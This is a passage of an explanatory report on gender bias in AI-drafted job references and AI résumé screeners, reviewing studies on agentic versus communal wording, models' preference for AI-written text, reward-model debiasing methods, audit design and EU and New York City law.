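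Such an audit could give a model the same manager's notes for Anna and for Mark. Some notes would mention both a finished project and help for colleagues, to test which the model puts first and what it leaves out. Repeating the test with short and detailed notes would show whether the gap comes mostly from what the model invents or from what it selects.

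## How human and automated readers respond to the wording

Agentic wording in a reference may make Anna seem more competent to human readers, but also less likable. Automated screeners favor women in some tests and men in others, depending on the job and the test's design. The screeners often favor AI-written text, but there is very little evidence on whether they favor agentic wording.

### The experiments behind backlash

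In *Self-Promotion as a Risk Factor for Women* (1998), the psychologist Laurie Rudman reports three experiments in which people rated self-promoting women as more competent than modest women, but less likable and less hireable. Men whose own results depended on the woman's performance did not penalize her for self-promotion. Modesty made men seem less competent and less hireable.

Rudman and Peter Glick studied hiring in *Prescriptive Gender Stereotypes and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (2001). Students judged applicants for a managerial job, given either a conventionally masculine description or a "feminized" one that put more weight on interpersonal skills. With the feminized description, the students discriminated against an agentic woman because she did not seem nice enough. They did not discriminate against women who came across as both agentic and communal.

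Nursing calls for communal qualities, so a purely agentic letter may be riskier for Anna than for a woman in sales. The risk also depends on whether a reward preference replaces communal words with agentic ones or adds agentic words to them. A letter that says Anna led the switch and patiently trained her colleagues should be safer than one that says only that she took charge. The women in Rudman's 1998 experiments praised themselves, though, and readers may be more forgiving when a manager does the praising.

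Real applications may show backlash too. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites a finding that women whose cover letters used less feminine language were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. In Madera and colleagues' study, the professors who rated communal letters lower couldn't have shown backlash, because they didn't know which applicants were women.

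### Biased suggestions about Jennifer

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a writing tool with a built-in preference. In it, 672 people in the United States compared two recent graduates, Jennifer and John, whose résumés showed matching qualifications for an entry-level job as a financial analyst. After reading the résumés, participants wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory, using a GPT-4o tool that suggested short phrases.

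The tool's suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions:

- agentic suggestions, such as "confident in financial analysis"
- communal suggestions, such as "warm and collaborative"
- neutral suggestions, such as "organized and responsible"

Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them. They accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer, and accepted text made up 39% of the words in her evaluations.

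The agentic version raised the share of competence words by 3 percentage points over the neutral version, or about five words in an evaluation of average length. This 3-point increase is roughly 30 times the gap in agentic adjectives that Madera and colleagues found in real letters, although the word lists differ. The communal version raised the share of warmth words by the same amount.

Participants then said whom they would trust to lead a difficult project. Jennifer was chosen by 98 people (about 44%) in the agentic group and 75 (about 34%) in the communal group. The p-value for this difference is 0.03, but a test of all three groups gives 0.072, and the agentic group did not differ reliably from the neutral one. Jennifer's ratings for leadership and assertiveness did not change reliably either. The evidence that agentic suggestions made her seem a better leader is therefore fairly weak.

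The effect on likability was clearer:

| Outcome | Agentic | Neutral | Communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy working with Jennifer more than John | 126 | 149 | 158 |
| People who would hire Jennifer | 44.6% | 41.5% | 39.7% |
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,446 | $64,132 | $64,174 |
| Average salary for John | $64,802 | $65,116 | $64,845 |
| Salary gap | $356 | $984 | $671 |

About 57% of participants who wrote with agentic suggestions expected to enjoy working with Jennifer more, compared with 67% of the neutral group and 71% of the communal group. The agentic group also rated her as less warm and less friendly.

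The hiring differences are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.49), but a useful effect is still possible. With about 222 people per group, the 95% range for the difference between the agentic and communal groups runs from about 4 points against Jennifer to 14 points in her favor.

### Did the salary gap close?

Liu and colleagues conclude that agentic suggestions eliminated the salary gap. The gap was statistically significant in the neutral and communal groups but not in the agentic group. This doesn't show that the gap differed between groups, because the researchers tested each group's gap against zero and report no test comparing the gaps.

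Their figures allow a rough version of that test. Dividing a gap by its t statistic gives its standard error, which is about $309 for the neutral group and $327 for the agentic group. The difference between the two gaps is then

z = (984 − 356) / √(309² + 327²) ≈ 1.4

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The 95% range for the change in the gap runs from an increase of about $250 to a decrease of about $1,500. Agentic suggestions may therefore have raised Jennifer's relative pay, but this experiment doesn't establish that they did.

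Half of the apparent narrowing of the pay gap came from lower offers to John. Compared with the neutral group, the agentic group offered Jennifer $314 more and John $314 less, even though his suggestions were neutral in both groups. Participants may have thought less of him next to Jennifer, or the drop may be noise. If communal wording lowered a woman's pay, the communal group should have had the widest gap, but its gap was smaller than the neutral group's.

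### Was it backlash?

Liu and colleagues call the drop in likability a sign of backlash. It fits, but the experiment can't separate backlash from two simpler explanations.

Nobody wrote about John with agentic suggestions. People may prefer not to work with a forceful colleague of either sex, and backlash requires a larger penalty for women:

backlash = drop in Jennifer's likability − drop in John's likability

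The experiment measures only Jennifer's drop.

The tool also suggested criticisms when a participant began a negative sentence about Jennifer. The agentic version could offer "less approachable in group settings" or "less attuned to others' needs". The communal version offered weaknesses in competence, such as "hesitant to take the lead", and the neutral version offered milder ones, such as "a bit of a perfectionist". Some participants may have liked Jennifer less because they had just written that she was unapproachable. A reward model that scores "led" above "supported" wouldn't necessarily add such criticism.

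The participants who rated Jennifer had also written about her, and they could see their own text as they rated her. Writing a description can change the writer's opinion. An employer who reads Anna's letter hasn't written it, so the same words could have a weaker effect. Liu and colleagues found no consistent sign that people who saw or accepted more suggestions judged Jennifer differently, so it is unclear how the suggestions worked.

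A reader may need little prompting to apply a gender stereotype. One participant in the neutral group commented that they hired John because Jennifer was "too kind for this type of industry", although the two had equivalent résumés and the tool had not suggested that she was kind.

### Automated readers and the wording of job ads

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested six open models with 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government website. For each ad, the model had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to interview. It saw no résumé, so it could use only the ad and the candidates' titles.

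Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%, while Llama 3.1 was the most balanced at 41.0%. To separate this overall preference from how each model matched men and women to jobs, the researchers adjusted the models' cutoffs so that each one chose women half the time. After the adjustment, Gemma divided men and women by occupation more than any other model. About 38% of the women it chose would have had to switch occupations to match the men's distribution, compared with 21% for the two models that divided them least. A model can therefore favor women overall and still steer them toward stereotypical work.

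With the same adjustment, most models picked women for jobs with lower advertised pay. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral. Llama 3, an earlier version of Llama 3.1, picked women for jobs that paid about 16% more, so even closely related models can show opposite pay gaps.

The researchers then looked for words in the ads that predicted Llama 3.1's choices. It was more likely to choose the woman when an ad mentioned empathy or motivating others, and the man when it mentioned aggression or supervision. In a broader word count, it tended to choose the woman when ads used more language about communication and helping others, and the man when they used more language about money, power and technology. The individual words that best predicted its choices explained nearly half of the variation in how likely it was to choose the woman.

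This resembles the communal-agentic division, but the ads also described different jobs. An ad that mentions empathy may be for a counselor and one that mentions supervision for a site manager, so the model may have responded to the occupation. The recruiter test by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, in which women scored lower for agentic ads, has the same weakness. When the same models played job seekers, women's interest in agentic and communal ads was almost equal (8.35 and 8.47 out of 10). The difference seems to depend on the role the model plays, so a test of how a chatbot advises applicants may not predict how it will screen them.

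A model's instructions can influence its choice between men and women more than the wording of the job ad does. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to adopt various personalities, it chose women 11% of the time as a disagreeable recruiter and more than 95% of the time as one very open to new experiences.

### Studies in which models favor women

Other studies had models judge résumés. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used made-up résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and with names that signaled gender and race. Five models scored about 361,000 of them from 0 to 100, according to the researchers' summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). All five gave women higher scores, by about 0.45 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

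That average combines an advantage for women of about 0.22 points among White candidates with one of about 0.68 points among Black candidates. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.223 points higher, Black women 0.379 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely than White men to advance, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

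Rozado gave 22 models a job description and asked them to choose between two CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised this to 58.9%. When labels that didn't favor either sex replaced the names, the models chose men and women equally often.

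The models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. The order of the CVs affected their choices more than the names did, so an applicant's position could matter more than her gender.

### Why the screening studies disagree

University of Washington researchers found nearly the opposite of Rozado. The three models they tested favored female-associated names only 11% of the time, the University of Washington reports. The designs differ in several ways:

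| Study | What the model judged | Task | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | A job ad and two titles | Choose one person | Chosen 1.4% to 87.3% of the time |
| VoxDev | One résumé with a name | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.45 points higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Rozado, paired CVs | A job description and two CVs | Choose one person | Chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado, single CVs | One CV with a name | Score from 1 to 10 | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
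| University of Washington | Résumés with names | Rank | Favored 11% of the time |

A forced choice can make a slight preference look large. The models Rozado tested consistently favored women when they had to pick between two CVs, but scored the same CVs almost equally when rating them one at a time. When choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X, the model had no qualifications to compare, so even a tiny association between gender and the job could decide nearly every case.

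The kind of model also matters. Rozado notes that an earlier résumé study used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and compare them, instead of chatbots that explain a choice. If the University of Washington result comes from such models, it is weak evidence of how a chatbot would judge Anna. Small model size is a less convincing explanation for the low callback rates in the Indian study, since Rozado's 22 models included small ones and all 22 favored women.

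In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates. They suspect, but did not test, that this comes from the later training developers use to correct biases. If they are right, an automated screener could favor women when given a name and still respond to stereotypes in the wording.

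The studies' findings are more consistent on how the gap between men and women varies by occupation than on the average gap. Rozado's models favored women more in occupations with more women (a correlation of 0.48), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models showed a similar pattern, and the Bocconi study found a gap that reversed between male- and female-dominated jobs. An and colleagues, however, found an advantage for women across job types. It is therefore uncertain whether Anna would be at a disadvantage if she applied to be an electrician.

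All of these studies vary the candidate's name or title, or the job. None varies whether the candidate's own résumé says "led" or "supported".

### Agentic wording or AI style?

A screener may also prefer a résumé because a language model wrote it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They had each of nine models write a new opening summary for every résumé, then choose between its own summary and the original.

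Larger models had a "self-preference" of 67% to 82% after the researchers adjusted for the style and content of the summaries. These figures are differences between two probabilities. For GPT-4o, the highest, the calculation is

91% − 9% = 82%

so GPT-4o would choose its own summary about ten times as often as the person's. It also tended to choose its own when human judges had preferred the person's version. Most models still favored their own text when they had only polished the person's summary.

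Agentic wording could explain part of this preference, but probably not all of it. The researchers adjusted for word-count measures of confidence and emotional tone, and for a rough measure of agency based on pronouns and the balance of verbs and adjectives, but they didn't use a list of agentic words. The AI summaries may also have included more facts from the rest of the résumé, although the researchers adjusted for overlap in content.

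Not every model prefers its own text to another model's. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Much of the advantage that model-written text has over human-written text may come from a style that many models share.

A much smaller test of commercial products found a similar pattern. *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes how the privacy campaign group Privacy International tested two recruiting platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Two staff members applied for a legal job and a technical job, each with a CV they had written and one from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both platforms, even though they contained unfilled placeholders in place of a degree or research topic.

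The size of the advantage is uncertain because the scores were inconsistent. Manatal scored the same ChatGPT CV at 55% and 78% in identical applications. On Talenteria's 10-point scale, the best ChatGPT score was 3.67 points higher than the worst human score, but comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the typical difference.

Keyword matching could explain the result. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the staff members had pasted the entire job listing into ChatGPT and asked it to use that information. Talenteria (2026) replied that its system doesn't intentionally favor AI-written CVs, and that a CV tailored to the listing may score higher because it contains more matching terms. The company has since replaced the OpenAI models it was using with newer ones.

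If matching explains the advantage, the value of agentic wording depends on the job ad. "Led" would help with an ad that asks for a leader, and "compassionate" with one that asks for a compassionate nurse. Since ads for male-dominated jobs contain more masculine words, a screener that rewards matches could favor agentic résumés for those jobs even if it doesn't favor agentic language in general.

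Some screening systems also rewrite the applicant's text before judging it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines résumé summaries that models write for recruiters, and gives examples in which the agency score changes sharply with the applicant's name. In one pair from GPT-4o-mini, a summary that mentioned project management and an "innovative environment" scored 0.97, and one that mentioned user consultation and a "communicative" role scored 0.06. These examples are extreme, and the scores are questionable, since a Llama summary about the ability to direct staff, which is plainly agentic, scored only 0.08. Still, if Anna writes "led" in her résumé, a summarizing model could remove it before anyone reads it.

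### When the writer and the screener share a preference

The same kind of model now often works on both sides. Talenteria was using OpenAI models to score applications when Privacy International submitted CVs from ChatGPT, which is also an OpenAI product. If the model that writes Anna's letter and the model that reads it both favor agentic language, their effects multiply:

gap in scores = screener's bonus for agentic text × agency gap in the text

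Suppose a screener scores a letter made up entirely of agentic sentences one standard deviation higher than a letter with none, and treats men and women alike. The letters start with an agency gap of 10 points, as in the earlier example of reward training. The table shows how many women pass if the cutoff passes 20% of men and scores follow a bell curve.

| Preference added when training the writing model | Agency gap | Women who pass, neutral screener | Women who pass, screener that favors agentic text |
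|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 20% | 17.3% |
| Same for everyone | 6.8 points | 20% | 18.2% |
| Larger for men | 21.8 points | 20% | 14.5% |

A gender-dependent preference in the writing model does no harm here if the screener ignores agentic language. If the screener rewards agentic language, the preference raises the shortfall for women from 2.7 points to 5.5. A uniform preference slightly reduces the shortfall here, but would increase it if the preference widened the agency gap.

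No study has measured the screener's bonus for agentic text, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size. It is also uncertain how often a writer and a screener share a preference. GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries suggests that the words a model tends to write aren't always the ones it scores highest.

A general preference for AI style could also produce a gender gap if men and women use AI at different rates. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, applicants who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. Xu and colleagues don't examine gender, and the advantage would be the same for men and women who used the tool equally. But suppose that 60% of men and 50% of women use it, and that 50% of AI-written résumés and 35% of the others get through. Then 44% of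 men and 42.5% of women would make the shortlist, even if the wording of their résumés did not differ by gender.

Having a person make the final decision may not undo these effects. In another University of Washington study, 528 people chose among male candidates of different races. They showed little bias without AI recommendations, but when a simulated AI gave them biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias. People might also follow recommendations biased by gender. Or they could react against the wording that helped a woman pass the screener, as Liu and colleagues' participants may have done with Jennifer. An agentic letter could then get Anna onto the shortlist but make her interviewer less eager to work with her.

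## Ways to reduce the gap and how well they work

More agentic wording can help Anna with one reader and hurt her with another, so it isn't clear that women's letters should be made more agentic. A developer or employer has to decide what counts as fair wording before choosing a remedy, because a remedy can meet one standard of fairness and fail another.

### Three possible targets

- **Identical wording:** people with identical records get the same text, apart from names and pronouns.
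- **Equal shares:** texts about men and texts about women have the same share of agentic language on average.
- **Wording fitted to the job:** the text stresses whatever the job requires, for men and women alike.

Computer scientists call the first target counterfactual invariance, and it doesn't suit every request. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They judged that the answers should match in 1,737 pairs, should differ in 379 (such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers), and could do either in the other 466. They admit that people could dispute these labels, but a request for a nurse's reference fits fairly well in the first group.

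The targets can conflict. Suppose a hospital group's letters are 50% agentic for every nurse and 70% agentic for every engineer, and that it employs 90 female and 10 male nurses, and 20 female and 80 male engineers. The averages are

women: (90 × 50 + 20 × 70) / 110 ≈ 53.6%

men: (10 × 50 + 80 × 70) / 90 ≈ 67.8%

The gap is 14 points even though Anna's letter matches Mark's and each female engineer's letter matches her male colleagues'. To close the gap, the employer would have to describe Anna more agentically than Mark, or stop fitting letters to jobs. Equal shares make more sense as a target within one occupation. Across a whole workforce, an employer could reach equal shares by understating what female nurses did and overstating what female engineers did.

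Identical wording for men and women passes this test for both jobs, but the test doesn't determine what the wording should be. If Anna and Mark both led a software switch and the chatbot writes that both "supported" it, it treats them alike but understates what each of them did. If managers ask female engineers to organize the team's training more often than male engineers, treating their records identically will also preserve that difference.

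Under the third target, a nurse's letter would concentrate on patient care and an engineer's on technical decisions. But the wording could fit the people who usually do the job instead of its duties. A letter written to match the popular image of a nurse might leave out the software switch, which Anna would need if she applied to run the ward. An engineer's letter might leave out the two years she spent training junior staff.

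Of the three targets, only matching the wording to the duties applies to a single job ad, because an ad has no person whose name can be swapped. An employer can keep "lead a team of six" and drop "dominant", which doesn't describe a duty. The recruiter test by Kitahara and Yamaguchi gives a weak reason to do so. Chat models recommended women less strongly for agentic ads, but those ads were also for different jobs.

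### Raising agentic language or valuing communal language

The argument for describing women in more agentic language is that their letters may understate what they did, most leadership jobs call for agency, and an applicant needs a letter that persuades current readers. The most serious objection is backlash. The experiment with Jennifer and John suggests that agentic wording can make a woman less liked without clearly improving her chances of being hired.

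Others would rather change how much communal qualities count. A hospital ward depends on nurses who calm frightened patients and help new colleagues, and an engineering team suffers if nobody explains anything. Editing out communal words as weaknesses accepts the vocabulary associated with men as the standard for everybody. But the person writing a letter can't change its reader. The psychology professors in the study by Madera and colleagues rated communal letters lower, and Anna would be at a disadvantage while her manager waited for such readers to change.

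The writer of a single letter often doesn't have to choose between agentic and communal language. Anna's manager can write that she led the switch and patiently trained 14 colleagues, if both are true. In Rudman and Glick's study, students did not discriminate against women who seemed both agentic and communal. A sensible target for references is therefore to use identical wording for identical records and to check that each letter includes the person's main achievements. An employer can then compare the share of agentic language in men's and women's letters within each occupation, treating a gap as a warning sign without forcing the shares to be equal.

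### Swapping names in the preference data

A reward model that favors different language for men and women directly violates the target of identical wording. One that favors the same language for both doesn't violate it, but can still move everyone's letters away from what the job requires. Most remedies at the reward stage address only one of these problems.

The simplest remedy for a gender-dependent preference is to copy each preference pair, swap the names and pronouns, and keep the label. Suppose labelers chose "led" over "supported" in 69% of pairs about men and 45% of pairs about women. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns score differences of 0.80 and −0.20, so its gender-dependent preference is 1.0. If there are equally many pairs about men and women, adding the swapped copies makes the rate 57% for both. The score difference becomes

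log(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28

for Anna and Mark alike. The gender-dependent preference is gone, but a uniform preference for "led" remains. The writing model could also still start from different drafts for men and women.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect of opening sentences such as "I am a woman" by adding altered examples to their reward models' training data. Those sentences stated the speaker's own gender, so the result may not apply to letters about someone else.

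### Penalizing a gap during training

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can correct for its bias while training the writing model. Demir and colleagues tried this with the Skywork reward model that they had found to favor male prompts. An identical response scored higher under the male prompt in 73.8% of comparisons. The average advantage was 0.38 points for responses originally written for the male prompt and 0.09 for those written for the female prompt. These two figures separate into

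flat bonus for male prompts = (0.38 + 0.09) / 2 ≈ 0.23

bonus for matching the prompt = (0.38 − 0.09) / 2 ≈ 0.15

Only the matching bonus affects training, because it rewards the writing model for tailoring its answers to men and women.

Their most successful remedy works on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer. In Anna's case, it would go as follows:

1. The writing model produces 16 drafts for Anna and 16 for Mark.
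2. A set of fixed rules changes the gendered words in Mark's drafts so that they describe a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets under Anna's prompt, which removes any flat bonus for men.
4. Training adds a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the two average scores.
5. The same comparison runs in the other direction under Mark's prompt.

The researchers first trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people, to keep its initial bias low. Ordinary reward training then made its answers more helpful but more dependent on race and gender. Three language models judged the answers on substance, assumed capability, tone and unrequested remarks about identity, and ordinary training led to the lowest scores on all four. Training with the new penalty led to the highest overall score and improved helpfulness by a similar amount to ordinary training.

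The method slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it. By the end of training, the reward model scored responses written for the group named in the prompt an average of 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than other responses, up from almost no difference at the start.

This method has two limitations for letters. First, its rules swap words like "she" and "father" but not first names, so a developer would have to add names. Second, the penalty compares only scores. If the reward model scores "led" and "supported" equally, Mark's drafts could always say "led" and Anna's always "supported" without penalty. If the model scored "led" higher for everyone, that difference would show up in the scores, but the method wouldn't remove the preference for "led".

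Another version of the penalty, which compared the model's word-by-word predictions, did well on yes-or-no tests of discrimination. But in open-ended answers, the same model inserted phrases about the person's race or gender, which the yes-or-no tests did not detect.

### Reward models trained to be fair

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a fairness requirement to reward model training. The developer supplies preference pairs marked by group, such as gender. Training penalizes the reward model if the average probability it gives to the labelers' choices differs between groups. Two variants of the penalty make the same comparison within narrower categories.

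The team trained reward models this way on PRISM, a collection of preferences with demographic information, and tested them on BBQ. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that there isn't enough information, and the bias score measures how far a model relies on stereotypes instead. For Gemma 2 2B, the bias score fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the variant, while accuracy changed by about one point at most. The bias scores of two other small models also fell.

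Equal prediction is a poor guarantee of equal wording, though. Suppose labelers choose "led" 69% of the time for men and "supported" 69% of the time for women, and the reward model learns both habits perfectly. On average, it gives the labelers' choices a probability of

0.69 × 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.57

for both sexes, so it meets the fairness requirement exactly. Yet its gender-dependent preference is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6, twice the largest difference in Anna and Mark's example. The model is equally good at predicting two opposite stereotypes.

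Choi and colleagues also prove that a writing model trained with their reward model is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error term. The proof uses their definition of fairness, so the model could still be less fair by another definition.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, address bias in how models read text instead of how they write it. Their reward model scores the reasoning a language model writes before making a decision. They generated about 255,000 reasoning steps from BBQ questions and had GPT-4o-mini label each biased or unbiased. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the researchers' 75% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

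To make a decision, the language model reasons through the case 32 times. Each line of reasoning gets a fairness score r, the average for its steps, and its vote on the final answer has a weight proportional to

e^(r / τ)

A smaller τ gives more weight to the fairest reasoning. In an example about a defendant's risk of reoffending, reasoning that cited the defendant's race scored 0.699, and reasoning that treated race as neutral scored 0.931. If these were the only two votes and τ were 0.2, the second would get 76% of the weight.

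In a hiring-related test, the team asked models to identify people's occupations from their biographies. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed by more than 20% with a Llama model and by about a third with a Mistral model. But this reward model mostly detects explicit stereotypes, and Hall and colleagues warn that it is less likely to catch bias that shows only in statistical patterns. For example, "Anna is supportive" is unobjectionable on its own and becomes evidence of bias only when compared with a letter that uses "led" to describe Mark.

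### Removing a uniform preference

None of these methods is designed to remove a uniform preference for agentic or communal words. The closest remedy is from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, they studied reward models' preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to contain more of one feature while changing as little else as possible. They then trained the reward models further on data that included pairs in which the rewritten response was marked as worse.

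After this training, reward models and people differed by an average of 10.0 percentage points in how often they chose the altered response, down from 20.5. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of the pairs, down from 39.4%, and maintained their performance on RewardBench.

The method should also work for agentic language, but nobody has tried it. Marking every agentic version as worse would probably create a preference for communal words. A developer who wants no preference could mark the agentic version as better in half the pairs and the communal version as better in the rest, which pushes the score difference toward zero under the Bradley-Terry formula. Matching human raters' preferences, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do, is riskier here because the raters may hold the stereotypes in question. More preference data or a different base model can also shift a uniform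 preference, though less predictably.

### Telling the model not to be biased

Most employers can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Wan and Chang tested this by adding an instruction about fairness to the end of 96 prompts from their benchmark for each kind of text. They also tested their own method, selective rewriting, in which their classifier finds the communal sentences in a finished text and the language model rewrites them to be more agentic.

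They report the results as variances between groups. For two genders, these convert to the agency gap by

agency gap = √(variance / 2)

The table gives the gap in percentage points. Variances have no direction, so some of these gaps may favor women.

| Text | Model | Original | With instruction | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | ChatGPT | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Letters | Mistral | 4.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
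| Letters | Llama 3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Biographies | ChatGPT | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Biographies | Mistral | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Biographies | Llama 3 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Professor reviews | ChatGPT | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Professor reviews | Mistral | 0.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Professor reviews | Llama 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The instruction narrowed the gap in three of the nine tests and widened it in six. Rewriting narrowed it in six, including all three tests with letters.

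These numbers are noisy. Mistral's reviews of professors had an original gap of 0.2 points in this sample but 4.1 in the full benchmark, so the apparent jump to 7.2 is at least partly due to this sample's low starting point. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the agentic share of individual essays had a standard deviation of about 16.5 points. If these texts vary as much, a gap measured on 48 texts per gender has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is larger than many of the changes in the table, though averaging several runs would reduce the error somewhat. The results are better evidence that instructions are unreliable than that they usually do harm.

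Instructions to avoid gender bias have also worked poorly in tests of other tasks. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model on choosing references for a paper, with instructions not to favor male authors or guess authors' gender from their names. The instructions reduced the bias slightly but not consistently. When most of the candidate papers were by women, they increased the models' preference for the majority. In the Bocconi study of résumés, asking models to be neutral did almost nothing, and asking them to favor women made them overcorrect.

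### What selective rewriting changes

Rewriting looks more promising, but it doesn't target the difference between men and women. Wan and Chang give the agentic shares for Mistral's professor reviews by race and gender. Averaged over the four racial groups, they are:

| | Men | Women | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 43.6% | 39.5% | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| After rewriting | 62.7% | 58.7% | 4.0 | 0.17 |

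The odds of an agentic sentence rose by a factor of about 2.2 for both men and women, as they would if the reward favored agentic language equally for both. The "before" figures appear to come from the full benchmark and the "after" figures from the smaller sample, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. The increase also varied between groups, with the agentic share rising by 24 percentage points for Hispanic women but only 13 for Black women.

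One would expect this result because the method chooses sentences by their wording, not by the person's gender. It pushes everyone toward agentic language, so the gap closes only if women's texts have more communal sentences to change. A nurse's letter could lose its description of how she treats patients. The same classifier also chooses the sentences and measures the result, so a rewrite counts as a success if the classifier labels it agentic, even if that label is wrong.

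Rewriting can also add claims that the original didn't make. In one published example, a review said that an accounting professor called Carmen went out of her way to make sure everyone was keeping up. The rewritten version credited her with "implementing effective teaching strategies". It also kept a remark about her being a Hispanic woman, which the version written with the fairness instruction had dropped. In a real reference, the added claim could be false and the remark could be embarrassing.

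A safer rewrite would draw only on the person's record. The model should change "supported the switch" to "led the switch" if Anna's notes show that she led it, and keep a sentence about her comforting patients if the notes confirm it. To include both agentic and communal language, training on good examples may work better than training on preference pairs, as Mahesh found with single sentences. Nobody has tested either approach on complete references for men and women.

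### An audit an employer or developer could run

No remedy is dependable, so anyone who uses one needs to measure its effect on their own documents. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, and its design would suit letters. The main test swaps the patient's name and gender together. Other tests change only the gender, or replace the name with another of the same gender and race to show how much the output changes when gender stays the same. The researchers also left out cases that a swap would make implausible, such as pregnancy.

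For references, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect real records from at least two occupations, such as nursing and engineering, and remove identifying details. Leave out records that a swap would make odd, such as one that mentions a women's football team.
2. Write the request the way managers really do, in a short and a detailed version.
3. For each record, make a male version, a female version and a second version with a different name of the original gender. Use many names.
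4. Generate several letters for each version with the same model and settings.
5. Count agentic and communal language separately, and record which achievements each letter mentions or invents.
6. Have people who can't see the names or pronouns judge how capable and how warm each person sounds.
7. Compare the male-female gap with the gap between two names of the same gender, within each occupation and overall.

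Step 5 needs more than one measure of bias because different measures often give different results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models that could look neutral on one gender test and strongly stereotyped on another. An audit should also check accuracy, since a letter can avoid stereotypes by being vague or irrelevant.

Opposite gaps in two occupations can cancel out in the overall average, as in the Bocconi study, so an audit should also report the average size of the gap, ignoring direction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report both averages for reward scores, along with how unevenly the occupations split between those where "he" scores higher and those where "she" does.

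The audit also has to be large enough. With a standard deviation of 16.5 points, detecting a 3-point gap four times out of five takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16.5² / 3² ≈ 470

letters per gender in each occupation. Comparing letters based on the same record reduces this number, since differences between records no longer add noise. A developer can generate that many in an afternoon. A small employer may have to settle for detecting large gaps, and should not treat a null result from 20 letters as a clean bill of health.

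Developers, unlike employers, can also run the two-by-two test on the reward model itself and repeat the letter audit before and after reward training.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act treats AI intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including AI for placing targeted job ads, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also treats AI intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for evaluating workers' performance, as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign people to oversee the system and tell workers and applicants that they are using it.

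The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for recruitment and employment systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

Screening tools clearly fall within the Act's category, but most drafting tools don't. A general chatbot that helps a manager write Anna's reference is not intended as a recruitment system. A product sold for evaluating staff could be covered even if it produces a written review, and so could one that summarizes applications for recruiters. The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare for a decision or improve work a person has already done, unless they profile people. It is still uncertain how far that exemption applies to writing tools.

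New York City's Local Law 144 makes a similar distinction. It requires a yearly independent bias audit of tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion by producing a score, classification or recommendation. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. A reference letter is none of those outputs, so the law doesn't require an audit of a model that drafts references, though it may require one for a model that scores them.

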